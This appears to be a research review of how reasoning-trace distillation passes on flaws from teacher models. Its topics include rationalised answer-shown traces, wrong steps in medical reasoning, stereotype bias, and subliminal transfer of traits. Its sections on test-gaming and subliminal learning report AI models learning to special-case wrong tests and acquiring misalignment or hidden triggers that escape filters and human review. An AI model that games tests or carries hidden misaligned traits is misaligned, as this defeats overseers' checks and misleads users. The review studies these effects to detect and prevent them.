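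- Traces from Qwen3-8B gave the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B an average penalty of 6.9 points, but the three seeds gave 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so this estimate is shaky.
- DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1, which had more room to improve, went from 79.6% to 89.7% when it trained on its own answer-blind traces, and to 82.4% when it trained on its answer-shown traces.
- In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution, the penalty was 9.5 points on one benchmark and 9.2 on another, even though every program in the training traces had passed its tests.

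The DeepSeek student shows that rationalised traces can still teach a model something. The larger of the two chemistry students described earlier is a stronger example, since it improved greatly on traces from a teacher that could see the answers. For a model that starts out bad at a task, flawed traces may be much better than none. Neither the chemistry experiment nor STaR compared hinted traces with traces written without seeing the answers for the same problems, so their results don't contradict the penalty.

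Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-blind students scored 37.6% and the answer-shown students scored 40.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Both differences were within the noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the test format, which requires a model to choose an option instead of writing a derivation.

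But both students had trained on mathematics, and the multiple-choice questions appeared only in the final test. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) trained three students of 3 to 4 billion parameters on traces for multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. When the teacher was given the correct option for every question and explained it, the students' accuracy suffered. So developers cannot assume it is safe to show the teacher the answers to multiple-choice questions.

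The same study tested a milder use of the answer. The teacher first attempted each question without seeing the answer. If it failed, it was shown the correct option and continued its own trace towards it. The students' average accuracy was 52.49% with these corrected traces and 51.61% with the teacher's uncorrected ones. With a shorter limit on the students' thinking, the scores were 52.65% with corrected traces and 52.78% with uncorrected ones. The safest reading of these single runs is that the corrections made little difference.

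### Leaving the answer out, or screening the teacher

The simplest fix is to generate traces without showing the answer and apply the same correctness filter. For Qwen3-8B, this preserved the original score. Lee and colleagues also compare this method with training on "gold data", the responses supplied with the collection their problems came from. Training on gold data gave 90.8% on MATH-500 with the same limit on trace length. The comparison is loose because the gold-data run used the whole collection, which covers several subjects, rather than only the 935 problems. Neither method beat the untrained model.

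Answer-blind generation also leaves out problems the teacher can't solve, which were the reason for showing it the answer. Following STaR, Lee and colleagues added hinted traces for only those problems. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 95.2% with answer-blind traces alone to 91.2% when hinted traces made up 45.8% of its training set. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, hinted traces made up 27.6% of the training set, and the score fell from 92.2% to 90.7%. Both scores fell even though the students had trained on more problems.

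If a developer has to show the answer, it may help to choose a teacher that is less inclined to announce it. The test is cheap: generate a small sample of traces with and without the answer, and see how much the answer-first rate rises. Lee and colleagues compared this rise with the penalty for eight models that trained on their own traces:

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Penalty on MATH-500 (points) |
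|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |

The correlation is 0.96. For four of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction in advance, and the errors ranged from 0.2 points for Nemotron-8B to 5.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. These results are impressive, but six of the eight penalties come from single training runs. The researchers also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise (45.5 points), because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy. The relationship may not hold for models that react so strongly to seeing the answer.

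A small penalty doesn't mean that training is harmless. DeepSeek's Llama student had the smallest penalty, but training on answer-blind traces still lowered its score from 77.8% to 65.8%.

### Filtering out suspicious steps

Zhang and colleagues developed HEAL, a method that accepts hinted traces but is meant to discard the worst ones. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, first makes 30 unaided attempts at each of 919 old AIME problems. If fewer than half succeed, the teacher makes another 30 attempts with the answer in the prompt. For problems with at most one success, HEAL also repairs failed attempts. It finds the sharpest rise in the teacher's uncertainty within the first third of a trace, keeps the text before that point, and has the teacher continue from there with the answer as a hint.

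The filter then splits each hinted trace into steps and calculates a suspicion ratio for every step $s_t$:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid x, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}.$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher assigns the step a lower probability given the previous steps. The denominator is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer once the step is in place, plus 0.01 to avoid division by zero. It is higher when the teacher assigns the correct answer a lower probability.

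In an invented example, a routine line of algebra has a perplexity of 3 and leaves the answer uncertain, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.5, so its ratio is about 2. The abrupt line "so the total must be 36" has a perplexity of 20 and leaves the answer almost certain, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.04, so its ratio is 400. The filter ignores the last two steps of each trace, where the answer is supposed to appear, and scores the trace by the highest ratio among the remaining steps. It then removes the 20% of traces with the highest scores.

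This approach can reject real insights because, like cheats, they are unexpected and suddenly make the answer obvious. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge random samples of 30 traces. Of the 30 that the filter had rejected, it judged 17 invalid or dependent on the given answer and 13 acceptable. Among the repaired traces, it judged 8 of 30 bad before filtering and 3 of 30 after. The filter therefore improves the training set but discards a fair amount of good reasoning.

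A Qwen2.5-14B student trained with the full method averaged 53.96% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.08% without the filter. Removing the repair step or the gradual introduction of harder traces instead caused almost the same drop, to 42.29% and 43.33% respectively, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the filter.

Even without the filter, the student did better than one trained only on unaided traces, which scored 35.63% when the teacher had 128 attempts per problem. This is the best evidence against a blanket ban on hints. Here the hinted traces covered problems that would otherwise be missing, and the student had a lot to learn, since it started at 19.17%. The repaired traces also begin with the teacher's own unaided work, which might prevent the early announcements of the answer that did so much damage in the other experiment. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues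 don't report an answer-first rate.

### Separating omitted steps from faked ones

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) wanted to use full solutions by human experts to teach models to solve problems beyond the models' reach. They distinguish two kinds of shortcut. Didactic shortcuts are steps that experts leave out but a human reader can fill in, such as the algebra behind "by the quadratic formula, we obtain". Rationalisation shortcuts occur when a model that has seen the solution fakes steps to reach the known result. In one example, a model derives a number with an irrational part and ignores that part to get the known answer.

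The method deals with the omitted steps first. A frozen copy of the student reads the expert's solution and writes a more detailed trace, about four times as long on average. This fills the gaps but introduces faked steps. To discourage the student from learning those, the researchers give another frozen copy only the final answer, where there is one, and a list of intermediate results. Because it has so little information, this copy tends to jump from one result to the next, so it serves as an example of what the student should avoid.

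Write $\pi_{\text{full}}$ for the copy with the full solution, $\pi_{\text{list}}$ for the copy with the bare list and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, which sees only the problem. At each token of the detailed trace, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{list}}),$$

which pulls the student towards the well-informed copy and pushes it away from the copy that jumps. Minimising this for a single token gives

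$$\pi_\theta(v) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{full}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{list}}(v)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

for each possible token $v$. Mendes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1, so the push is gentle. Suppose the well-informed copy finds two tokens equally likely, but one of them is nine times as likely under the bare list. The student's target gives that token only about 22% less probability than the other.

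The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Its pass@128 on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, but its pass@1 fell slightly, from 9.8% to 8.8%. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems, they compared versions of the loss at pass@128:

| Training | Pass@128 on BeyondAIME |
|---|---|
| Both terms of the loss | 46.0% |
| Only the pull towards the copy with the full solution | 44.0% |
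| No training | 41.0% |
| Imitating the copy with the bare list | 38.1% |

The order matches the theory's prediction and is good evidence that jumping between results is a bad habit to learn. But the contrastive term added only two problems out of 100. Most of the improvement came from the detailed traces and the well-informed copy.

The contrastive term mattered more when the comparison was with ordinary trace distillation on the detailed traces. Students trained with ordinary distillation did better on the training problems but worse on new ones, as we would expect if they had learned the faked steps. STaR's rationalisation and plain training on the experts' solutions both made the model worse than it was before training.

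This method needs a reasonably capable student. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, gained nothing at pass@128 and got slightly worse at pass@1. The method also needs expert solutions, which are expensive, so it can't replace answer-blind generation for most large training sets.

### Correct programs that teach test-gaming

A prompt can also contaminate traces without revealing any answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, and the only way to pass it is to add a special case for that input. The system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and 28% of its programs gamed the tests.

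The researchers sampled ten programs per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before training, even though every program in its training set was honest. When the researchers trained on the model's honest programs but left the system prompt in place, the rate of test-gaming fell.

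The reason is probably in the traces. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it notes that it could build a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decides to write the correct logic first. Training on these traces without the system prompt teaches the model to bring up such workarounds unprompted, and it may use one on a new problem.

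The effect also appeared when other models trained on GPT-4o-mini's traces. GPT-4o gamed the tests more often after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, gamed them less often than before, but still more often than when they trained with the system prompt in place. This suggests that the readable content of the traces contributes to the effect, since a signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up would not have affected the other models. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so such a signal may also contribute.

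Training on the programs without the reasoning would directly test whether the reasoning text passes on the habit. Several commenters on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested this, and ariana_azarbal agreed that it would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it. The mathematics experiment therefore provides better evidence, because most of the damage disappeared when Lee and colleagues deleted a single line from each trace.

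## Wrong steps and social biases

A correctness filter also keeps traces that contain false statements, as long as the final answer is right. A student trained on them may repeat the teacher's mistakes. It may also make new ones, because it imitates the teacher's way of writing but lacks the teacher's knowledge. In the best-documented case, from medicine, new mistakes explain most of the damage. There is little good evidence so far that students get social biases, such as agreeing with stereotypes, from their teachers.

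### Why more data doesn't remove a teacher's error

Suppose a teacher repeatedly estimates a quantity whose true value is $f$, and its $i$-th estimate is

$$t_i = f + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $b$ is a systematic error, the same every time, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A student that minimises its squared error on $n$ such estimates learns their average, $\hat{f} = f + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$. If the random errors are independent, then

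$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f} - f)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b = 3$ and $\sigma = 10$, the expected squared error is 109 after one estimate, 10 after a hundred and 9.01 after ten thousand. More data reduces the random part of the error but does not change $b^2$.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a more general result for regression, where the randomness comes from noise in the teacher's training data. Their bound on the student's error has the same two parts, a noise term and the teacher's squared bias. For one family of models, they also show that a student matching a biased teacher keeps a constant error, regardless of sample size or tuning.

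One remedy is to have the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of the answers. Suppose a teacher shrinks everything it estimates to 80% of its true size. If the true value is 100, the teacher gives 80, and a student that copies it stays at 80. If the teacher instead estimates how far the student falls short, it estimates the gap of 20 as 16, and the correction moves the student to 96. The next round brings it to 99.2. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now only slows the corrections. This method requires true answers to compare with the student's, and for reasoning traces, developers usually have the correct final answer but not the correct steps.

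Yamamoto and Wainwright tested their method on simulated data and image classification, and the analogy with language models is loose. A language model samples text instead of averaging it, so a student can also reproduce the teacher's random slips. A majority vote over many samples mostly cancels out scattered slips, but not a mistake that the teacher makes in most of its traces. The correctness filter catches such a mistake if it changes the final answer, but not if it occurs in a step that the answer doesn't depend on.

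### Better answers with worse steps

A reasoning trace for a medical exam question can misdescribe a disease and still end on the right option. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 for 10,178 questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question had two traces, both with correct answers. They then tested the student on 1,273 new questions, taking the most common of 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 74.7% before training to 84.1% after it, and the student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

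The researchers then split one trace per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check each step by itself. Kimi saw the question, the correct answer and the single step, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence and judge only the facts. Two clinical experts independently checked a sample of 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of steps with a factual error, leaving out steps that the judge marked as uncertain:

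| Source of the traces | Kimi-K2.6 | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.3% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Student before training | 30.6% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| Student after training | 50.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |

In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, but the trained version equated an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

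The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The clinicians' labels showed a rise of about 13 points, compared with nearly 20 for Kimi's, and the clinicians agreed with each other on 81.6% of the labels. Ratings from two smaller judge models showed rises of just under 8 points, although these models gave no rating for more than half of the steps. When Kimi wasn't given the correct answers, its labels on 500 of the questions still showed a large rise, from 28.8% to 46.2%.

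Simple copying can't explain this. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the trained student's steps had the teacher's error rate and the rest had the student's old one. The overall rate would be

$$17.3\lambda + 30.6(1 - \lambda),$$

which is never above 30.6%. The more the student resembled its teacher, the fewer errors it should have made. Instead it made errors at a higher rate than either model. Its traces also got shorter, from 8.8 steps to 7.0, but that isn't the explanation either, since the number of flagged steps per trace rose from 2.4 to 3.2. The teacher averaged 0.9.

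A second student gives more evidence that students don't mainly copy their teacher's errors. It learned from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher that had errors in 31.5% of its steps on a sample of 500 questions. If they did, this one should have done worse than DeepSeek's student, but Kimi flagged 41.1% of its steps, compared with 50.3% for DeepSeek's student.

Jiang and colleagues think the student learns to write like an expert without being able to support each claim. For example, DeepSeek might write a confident sentence about which test rules out a disease, and the student then writes the same kind of sentence without reliably knowing which test is right. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers haven't identified the mechanism. They did find evidence against one alternative, that the student picks an answer first and then justifies it. Before writing any reasoning, the original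 model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, while the trained model gave its eventual answer only 0.64.

Rationalised traces account for some of the damage. When DeepSeek got a question wrong five times in a row, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that. This procedure produced 870 of the 20,356 training traces (4.3%). On 500 test questions, the error rate per question rose by an average of 16.0 points for the main student and 11.8 for one trained without those traces. The rationalised traces therefore seem to have caused about a quarter of the rise, but each student was trained only once, so some of this difference may be chance.

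The answers could improve while the steps got worse because choosing between four options is much easier than explaining the choice. In the 64-sample vote, training changed the answers to 159 questions from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. For 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the original model's second most common answer, so a modest shift in votes was enough.

Keeping only this student's traces with correct answers would still leave many flagged steps. On the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who trained another model on these traces would pass on many false statements. Readers would get little warning, because the student used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before training.

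### Other students and other subjects

The researchers repeated the audit with four other students on medical questions, and with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In each case they trained the student on traces for the same kind of question they tested it on. They measured accuracy here using one trace per question.

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged steps before | Flagged steps after |
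|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Mistral-7B is the exception among the medical student models. It started out much weaker and apparently learned new medical knowledge from the traces, which improved both its steps and its answers. On ARC-Challenge, the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, so a false step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

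The GSM8K result matters most for mathematics, but it is hard to interpret. The student's error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3% after training, as it did in most of the medical experiments, while accuracy barely changed. The teacher's own error rate was 8.8%, so copying could explain the first 2.1 points of the rise but not the remaining 2.5. The teacher's traces were also worse than the untrained student's on a sample of problems from MATH, a competition-level set. Because the teacher did worse than the untrained student on both sets, Jiang and colleagues don't count mathematics as a replication.

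Kimi also abstained on 13.5% of the trained student's steps on GSM8K, compared with 0.7% before training. The share of wrong steps would rise by 3.1 points if all the unjudged steps were correct, and by 15.9 if they were all wrong. I treat this as weak evidence that students also make new errors in mathematics, probably on a smaller scale. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the final answer wrong, so checking answers catches more wrong steps in mathematics than in medicine.

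### Traces that are wrong on purpose

The medical student's answers improved even though its steps got worse, which raises the question of how much the steps matter to the answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this by training students on deliberately wrong traces. They generated the traces with fixed rules instead of a teacher model, so they knew exactly which steps were false.

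One of their tests, CoTempQA, asks about events that overlap in time. A passage might list a man's jobs with their dates, and the question is who else employed him while he worked at a certain university. A correct trace names how the two jobs relate in time and cites the relevant line of the passage. A wrong trace names a different relation and cites an irrelevant line, but the correct answer still follows. The researchers compared students trained on each kind of trace with students trained on answers alone. They did the same with MARCO, which consists of real search queries, and bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles. The table shows how often the final answers were right:

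| Test and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTempQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTempQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

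Students trained on wrong traces were more accurate than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and 2.7 to 8.2 points less accurate in the other four. So wrong traces didn't reliably lower accuracy, but given those four losses, it would be too strong to call them harmless.

Training on wrong traces changed what the students wrote. On CoTempQA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation 47.1% of the time after training on correct traces and 20.4% after training on wrong ones. It cited the right line 79.0% of the time after correct traces and 56.9% after wrong ones. The 56.9% is surprisingly high for a student that had only seen wrong lines cited, so it may not have copied the traces very closely. On MARCO, students trained on wrong traces were better at finding the right passage than those trained on correct ones, an odd result that Bhambri and colleagues don't explain.

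The main limitation is that these students hardly needed the traces. In five of the seven comparisons, training on answers alone did better than training on correct traces, presumably because a model can often find the answer directly in the passage. A wrong trace does little harm if the model can ignore it. The answer to an AIME problem usually depends on earlier steps, so I expect wrong traces to do more harm there. In both settings, though, a student can learn false steps and right answers from the same examples, and a test of its answers may not reveal the false steps.

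### Stereotypes after distillation

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues report that distilled reasoning models agree with stereotypes more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models. They gave each model statements such as "Rich people are smelly" and asked whether it agreed. A language model then judged whether each response was stereotyped. With a neutral system prompt, the average rate of stereotyped responses was 4.91% for the instruction-tuned models and 10.50% for four students of R1.

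Nearly all of this increase comes from one small model:

| Size and family | Instruction-tuned model | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, Qwen | 16% | 39% |
| 7 billion, Qwen | 2% | 2% |
| 8 billion, Llama | 0% | 1% |
| 14 billion, Qwen | 0% | 0% |

The four instruction-tuned models in the table average 4.5%. The published figure is slightly higher and matches the average of all 11 baseline entries in the study. Those entries also cover two other kinds of training and include the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times. Without the smallest pair, the averages are 0.7% and 1.0%.

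Kini and colleagues suggest that students can adopt and amplify the teacher's biases, but their comparison doesn't isolate the teacher as the cause. They didn't test R1, the teacher, so their study can't show whether it had the bias. Their comparison with instruction-tuned models has the same problem as the one in Hu and colleagues' study of trace length, because DeepSeek started most of its students from other versions of these models. A student might agree with stereotypes because its starting model was never trained to reject them. A small model that tends to agree with any statement would also get a high score.

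The same study also compares four s1.1 models, which other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, with the matching instruction-tuned models. With the neutral prompt, the s1.1 models' rates were 15.6%, 0.8%, 0.5% and 1.0%, compared with 16%, 1%, 2% and 0% for the instruction-tuned models. Training on traces therefore doesn't generally make a model agree with stereotypes.

The evidence of a change is more consistent when the system prompt allows the model to ignore content policies and encourages it to be rude. With that prompt, all four students of R1 gave more stereotyped responses than their baselines, by 19, 4, 1 and 4 points, and the s1.1 models got worse too. This looks more like a loss of resistance to bad instructions than a prejudice learned from the teacher. But when the prompt also instructed the model to hate a particular group, the 8-billion-parameter student's rate of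 stereotyped responses was 22%, compared with 79% for its baseline, so the loss of resistance isn't uniform.

A student can also end up more biased than its teacher without copying a bias. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied classifiers that learn to match a teacher's output probabilities. Such models often rely on misleading cues, such as identifying a water bird by the water behind it. The paper measured this reliance as the gap between accuracy on ordinary examples and accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. The gap was often wider for students than for their teachers, and using a larger teacher didn't reliably narrow it.

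Distillation may not have harmed the students. They did better on ordinary examples than models of the same size trained without a teacher, and about equally well on misleading ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger. Cheng and colleagues didn't study reasoning traces, but their results show why a student's bias score should be compared with that of a similar model trained without the teacher, as well as with the teacher's own.

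### A political bias that didn't transfer

CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds models for financial firms, measured bias in the teacher as well as the students. Its founder, cgorlla, describes the study in the company's release post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which tends to refuse politically sensitive questions about China or answer them in China's favour. The students were versions of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, trained on financial reasoning.

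A model might avoid sensitive questions about China because it avoids all sensitive subjects, so CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored every response from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated with human scores at 0.948 on a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by 45.45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese questions. Each student's gap was within one point of its original model's.

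The teacher's strong bias clearly didn't reach the students, but this was an easy test to pass. The training data contained nothing sensitive about China, so it included no examples of the teacher refusing or distorting anything. The teacher and students also came from different original models, which makes it less likely that a trait would pass through unrelated text. The training set had only 176 examples, according to a passage of CTGT's write-up that a commenter quoted. The method also differed from ordinary trace distillation, because the students wrote their own solutions, received a hint where they went wrong, and trained on the next 100 tokens of the corrected version.

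Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers a single pairing of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. These results don't show that a DeepSeek teacher is safe for every purpose. If a developer used it to write traces about Chinese history, the student would be trained to reproduce its omissions like any other regularity in the text, and a correctness filter would only catch omissions that changed the answer. cgorlla says CTGT next plans to pair a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese model family such as Qwen, where transfer through unrelated data seems more likely.

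## Traits carried by traces that never mention them

A model can sometimes acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. So the fact that CTGT's traces were about finance doesn't fully explain why they didn't pass on DeepSeek's political bias. Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

Unlike with copied habits and shortcuts, a reader who knows exactly which trait to look for still can't find it in the data.

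### From number sequences to mathematics

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, introduced the effect with lists of numbers. They prompted a model to love owls, asked it to continue number sequences, and discarded every response that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences and asked it for its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animals or trees 12% of the time.

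In the experiment closest to trace distillation, Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. Such fine-tuning can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects too. The teacher wrote chains of thought for mathematics problems. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and used a language model to remove any whose reasoning looked misaligned. They trained the original model on the rest and tested it with free-form questions.

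This student became misaligned, but control students trained on traces from aligned teachers did not, so training on mathematics traces wasn't enough to cause the change. Filtering the traces for correctness doesn't prevent this, because the harmful trait doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

Several checks suggest that readable content does not carry the traits. Cloud and colleagues searched their datasets by hand and with language models, and neither method reliably detected the traits. A replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), trained a classifier to distinguish the number sequences of a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

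The evidence is weaker for mathematics traces than for number sequences, because traces contain ordinary language and a filter might miss a subtle hint. Training an unrelated model on the same data could help rule out such hints, since that model should pick up readable hints but not a signal specific to the teacher's base model. Cloud and colleagues ran this comparison on number sequences and found that the traits didn't reliably transfer to unrelated models, but that result doesn't show what carried the misalignment in the mathematics traces.

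### How much mathematics traces can carry

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give figures for misaligned teachers and mathematics. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful responses about medicine or sport and used them as teachers for the original model. One set of students trained on the teachers' solutions to problems from MATH. Another trained on the teachers' responses to varied, harmless requests, after a filter had removed any that looked misaligned. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to questions about medicine and sport:

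| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students trained on mathematics solutions | 25.6% |
| Students trained on responses to varied requests | 57.6% |

The mathematics solutions passed on about a quarter of the teachers' added misalignment, and the other responses passed on about two thirds, even though each pass through the data included more than six times as many mathematics examples.

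These figures compare the students with the untrained model, and fine-tuning on any data might weaken a model's safety training. That probably isn't the main cause of the difference, because Askin and colleagues also found that training on an aligned teacher's outputs made misaligned students safer, regardless of the data source.

Simple preferences transfer less consistently through mathematics. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) prompted five open models to love a particular animal while solving GSM8K problems. They removed wrong answers and mentions of the animal, then trained each model, without the prompt, on the traces it had written with the prompt. The probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.2 points for students of an unprompted teacher. Most of this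 average comes from Gemma-3-4B, where the probability rose by 13.3 points. It rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points in the other four models, and for two of them the result was indistinguishable from zero.

In the replication with number sequences, Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral-8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. The researchers couldn't repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for that model.

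More complex traits can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of better letter counting, a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose training a teacher to love owls raises a weight that also slightly affects which digits it writes. A student that starts with the same weights can match those digits by raising the same weight, which also increases its liking for owls. In an unrelated model, different weights affect the digits, so matching the digits has no particular effect on its liking for owls.

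Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that teacher and student both start from, and let $L_T$ be the loss that the teacher trained on to acquire its trait. The teacher takes one small step to

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d, \qquad d = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, and arrives at $\theta_S$. The theorem states that, for small enough steps,

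$$L_T(\theta_S) \le L_T(\theta_0).$$

Imitating the teacher can't make the student worse at the teacher's objective, even if the imitation data is unrelated to that objective.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises half its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training inputs change with the parameters. The teacher's step changed those outputs by about $\varepsilon J d$. With learning rate $\eta$, the student therefore moves by about $\eta \varepsilon J^\top J d$, and the teacher's loss changes by

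$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top (\theta_S - \theta_0) \approx -\eta \varepsilon\, d^\top J^\top J d = -\eta \varepsilon \, \lVert J d \rVert^2,$$

which is never positive. If the trait left no mark on the teacher's outputs for these inputs, $Jd$ is zero and, to this approximation, nothing passes on. Otherwise the student moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction.

Real trace distillation breaks most of the theorem's assumptions:

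- Teachers usually train for many steps, and a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt hasn't changed its parameters at all.
- The student also takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the first one.
- The student sees sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full probabilities. The gradient is the same on average over many samples, but a small dataset gives a noisy estimate of it.
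- A correctness filter changes the distribution the student imitates, so the target is no longer exactly the teacher's.
- Many students start from a different model, which removes the theorem's central condition.

The effect can survive many training steps, at least in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones that its training ignores. A student that starts with the same weights as the teacher learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit in training, but it classified an average of 55.3% of digits correctly across 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

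The student's updates pointed slightly towards the teacher's objective on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. So a very weak but persistent alignment was enough to transfer most of a skill.

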